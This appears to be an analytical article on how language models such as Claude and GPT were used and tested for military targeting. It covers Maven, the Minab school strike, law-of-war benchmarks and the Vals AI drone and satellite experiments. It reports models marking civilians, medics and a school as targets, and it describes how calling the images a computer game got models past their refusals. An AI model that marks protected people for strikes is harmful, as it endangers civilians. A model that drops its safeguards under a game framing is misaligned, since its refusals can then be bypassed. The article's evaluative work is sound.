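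"Target identification" could mean that Claude summarised the file on a site people had already chosen, or that it proposed the site. AI Productivity, a software website and a weak source for such an important claim, lists more specific tasks, including suggesting hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranking them by importance. An article in Scientific American leaves open whether Claude picks out people of interest from intelligence, much as Lavender did in Gaza. CSIS thinks the government may be using Claude to write parts of Maven's code, but says nobody has confirmed this. There is no public evidence that Claude handled the entry for the Minab school.

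### Why the errors are harder to score

Testers can simply score the boxes an image detector draws if they know what is in the picture. A language model's prose can be wrong in more ways. The model may invent a fact, leave one out, treat an old report as current or draw a conclusion that the reports do not support.

If a briefing contains 50 statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The danger also depends on which errors occur, since a wrong road number may not matter but a missing sentence about a school can be fatal. To count omissions, someone has to read all the source documents, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

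A proposed course of action is even harder to score, since there may be several good ones. Scale AI, a company that labels data and tests models, makes this point about foreign policy advice, which often has no standard answer key. Testers can ask experts to grade the advice, but then the score partly depends on the experts.

A language model may also give a different answer about the same picture if the user describes the task differently, whereas an ordinary detector takes no such instructions. Testers therefore have to vary the questions as well as the pictures.

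Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls generative AI a flawed technology for targeting and writes that it is often only 50% accurate. No single figure can describe these models' accuracy, since the same model may do well on a legal quiz and badly at identifying where a photograph was taken. But she is right to worry that they invent facts, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one, so a hurried reviewer has no reason to stop and check it.

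### What testing came before the war

There appears to be no public record of an independent test of Claude in Maven before the war. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual excluded generative AI, so its rule about unseen test data did not apply. Staff had some time to get used to the tool, and the Pentagon and Palantir may have run secret tests, but neither organization has published any results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes the Pentagon's efforts as pilot programmes and ad hoc or vendor-led evaluations. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf says military and safety-critical systems have always required independent assessment of suppliers' claims.

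Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in June 2025, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that armed forces are still trying to develop tests for problems such as over-reliance on AI. She adds that the models, the agencies and the war zones are all opaque. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *ARMOR 2025*, writing that current benchmarks fail to show whether language models can operate within military constraints.

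AI companies have spent far more effort on other dangers than on military targeting. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that the debate about misuse had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, for which armed forces already used AI.

### Military benchmarks

The US Army's MilBench benchmark measures how much a model knows about Army subjects. To test whether models also follow the rules, Johns and colleagues turned clauses from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation into 519 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

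These scores probably overstate the models' ability. One sample question is about an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The wrong answers are that any civilian death makes the attack illegal and that civilians have no protection, so a reader who knew no law could find the right answer by picking the moderate one. The question does not test whether a model can judge if 15 deaths are excessive in a particular case, as an officer in a war has to. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions, although people checked them. Most of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

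In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a more realistic task. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and weapons, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Experts in military law wrote checklists that three language models used to judge whether each recommendation was legal.

| Model | Legal recommendations | Scenarios refused |
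|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model broke the law in about one in twelve decisions where a legal limit applied. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rate may be lower in routine work. The three models used as judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among those tested. A majority vote decided the legal scores, which limits how much any one judge could bias the results in its own favour, but judges from outside the test would have been better.

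The last three models in the table can run on a laptop, which an army might want if it expects to lose its data link. They did far worse than the others, and compressing them to run faster lowered their scores further. Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 31% to 7.5%, and it still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision, well over the five-second limit Li and colleagues had set.

A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude, but a smaller share of its recommendations were legal. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. An army's software could therefore work in one war but refuse to answer in the next.

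Anthropic published its own tests, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, in September 2026, more than six months after the war in Iran began. The paper is mainly about misuse of the company's products, but the tasks resemble military ones. In one, models read invented social media posts from two protest movements and sorted people into targets, close associates and bystanders.

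Anthropic scores this task with F1, an average that weights precision and recall equally. F1 alone doesn't show precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly identified, which matters most in targeting. A system with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. But one in ten of the people the first system flags is the wrong person, compared with four in ten for the second.

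Another task was to work out where a photograph was taken. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model on this test, had a median error of 37 km over 6,000 photos and placed 23.7% of them within 1 km. Top players of a geography game did worse on a similar task. Estimates this accurate could help an intelligence agency decide where to look, but they are far too imprecise for aiming a weapon. Anthropic leaves fixing a position on a battlefield in near-real time to future research.

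Anthropic also had models write terminal guidance software for a simulated drone. The code from Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but only 8% when the car's colour blended in. The company writes that nothing substitutes for testing in hardware if the software has to work on a battlefield.

### The Vals AI experiment

In November 2026 the American testing company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which describes an experiment on 14 models from eight developers. The experiment tested whether general-purpose models would take part in finding targets and, if they did, what they would mark. It used three settings: pictures from attack and observer drones, a simulated drone survey, and real satellite images of Minab.

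To make the drone pictures, the researchers built a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed cameras at almost 200 points. SecurityLab's *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* (2026), an article on a Russian technology news site, says they then used a neural network to add terrain detail, video interference and the markings of a drone's display. The models had to draw boxes around every visible military target.

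The researchers' prompts described the picture either as a real scene, in some cases with wounded people and medical staff present, or as an image from a computer game. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports how often two of the models marked at least one target.

| Model | Realistic account | Computer game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |

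These percentages mainly measure whether a model takes part at all, because, as SecurityLab points out, they cover any marked target, including real military ones. A model that marks one tank and stops counts the same as one that marks the tank, an ambulance and three medics. Vals AI writes in its key points that models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers, but it gives no rate there. An army would need those rates separately to tell a model that marks one medic in 50 from one that marks one in two.

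The game framing would be a serious weakness if refusals were the main protection against misuse, since anyone can use it. An army that buys a model would not need the framing, because it could ask the supplier for a version that does not refuse. Johns and colleagues count a refusal as an error, because an officer with a lawful question needs an answer.

In the survey, a model looked at pictures from an observer drone and reported whether it could see anyone. Each positive report led to a simulated strike, and the model's next picture showed the wreckage and casualties. Most models continued, and in one run GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and saw the aftermath of 20 strikes. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped in one sequence after eight strikes, whose victims included children and a surrendering soldier. In one scenario it refused to continue in about 90% of sequences, but the refusal rate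 fell to about 20% when the researchers made the pictures look like a computer game.

The satellite test comes closest to measuring accuracy, because the researchers knew one of the buildings was a school. They used pictures from 2024 and 2025, and the more detailed ones showed children on the playground. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) gives the share of trials in which each model marked the school, with 32 trials per condition.

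| Model | Without the game | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The zeros do not prove that OpenAI's models recognised the school. GPT-6 Astra rarely marked anything in the drone pictures until the researchers mentioned a game, so it may have declined to mark targets here too. Once it took part, it chose the school in more than a quarter of trials.

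Claude's 69% is 22 of 32 trials, which is consistent with a true rate from about 50% to 84%. The one extra trial in the game condition is too small a difference to be meaningful. All the trials concern the same school, so they show how consistently a model errs at this site, not its error rate for schools near military bases in general.

SecurityLab adds that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the school in only 6% of trials. An upgrade from the same company may therefore have made this error more than ten times as common, unless the older model was less willing to mark anything. Central Command used Claude in February, but it isn't public which version.

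The experiment has other limits, most of which Vals AI acknowledges. Most of the drone pictures were artificial, and models may do better or worse on real video. The models worked outside any military system, without the maps, intelligence files and reviewers that Maven's users have. Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the laws of war, and it never asked a model to decide on a strike. It also considered general-purpose models too slow and drones' onboard computers too limited for live targeting at the time.

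A more immediate use for these models would be labeling battlefield footage to train other software. If they marked an ambulance as a target, the software trained on that footage would learn the same error. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the examples violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on updates that cover drones.

### Anthropic's case against fully autonomous weapons

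Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 26 February that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (quoted in Digby's Blog). The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. American strikes on Iran began hours later, and the military reportedly used Claude in them.

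Shoker notes that Amodei's argument leaves room for autonomous weapons once the models improve, and Amodei named no error rate at which he would change his mind. His argument also does not rule out Maven, where a person approves each strike. If the models are too unreliable to act alone, Maven's safety depends on people catching the models' mistakes, and nobody stopped the strike at Minab.

The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Shoker wonders why the two sides fought at all, since American policy already requires human judgement over the use of force. She suggests, as one possibility, that they disagree about what such judgement requires in practice. The Pentagon does not seem to have answered Amodei with test results.

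The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and the company went to court. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

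The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, because a supplier that can change a model after a test can invalidate the result. Khlaaf gives the example of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which praised Hitler after its developers changed its standing instructions. An army can guard against this by using only the version it has tested and repeating the test on each update before installing it.

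### Whether the replacements were tested

CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but it could not establish which of these, if any, would run in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily", referring to the work of connecting them to secure systems. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* similarly describes removing Claude as disentangling assets, people and knowledge.

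There is no public evidence that anyone tested a replacement for Claude on targeting work. Palantir says its software can run many models. This makes switching easier, but a new model may make different mistakes, as the gap between two versions of Claude on the Minab images suggests. Reviewers who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong would also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. OpenAI's national security lead accepts that no language model is foolproof, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

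Ten analysts could prepare a useful comparison of the old and new models in a week, spending an hour on each of 400 past intelligence files. Each file would contain one known fact that should stop a strike, such as a note that a building has become a clinic, and both models would summarise every file. If the old model left out that fact in 2% of cases and the new one in 6%, a test of this size would usually detect the difference.
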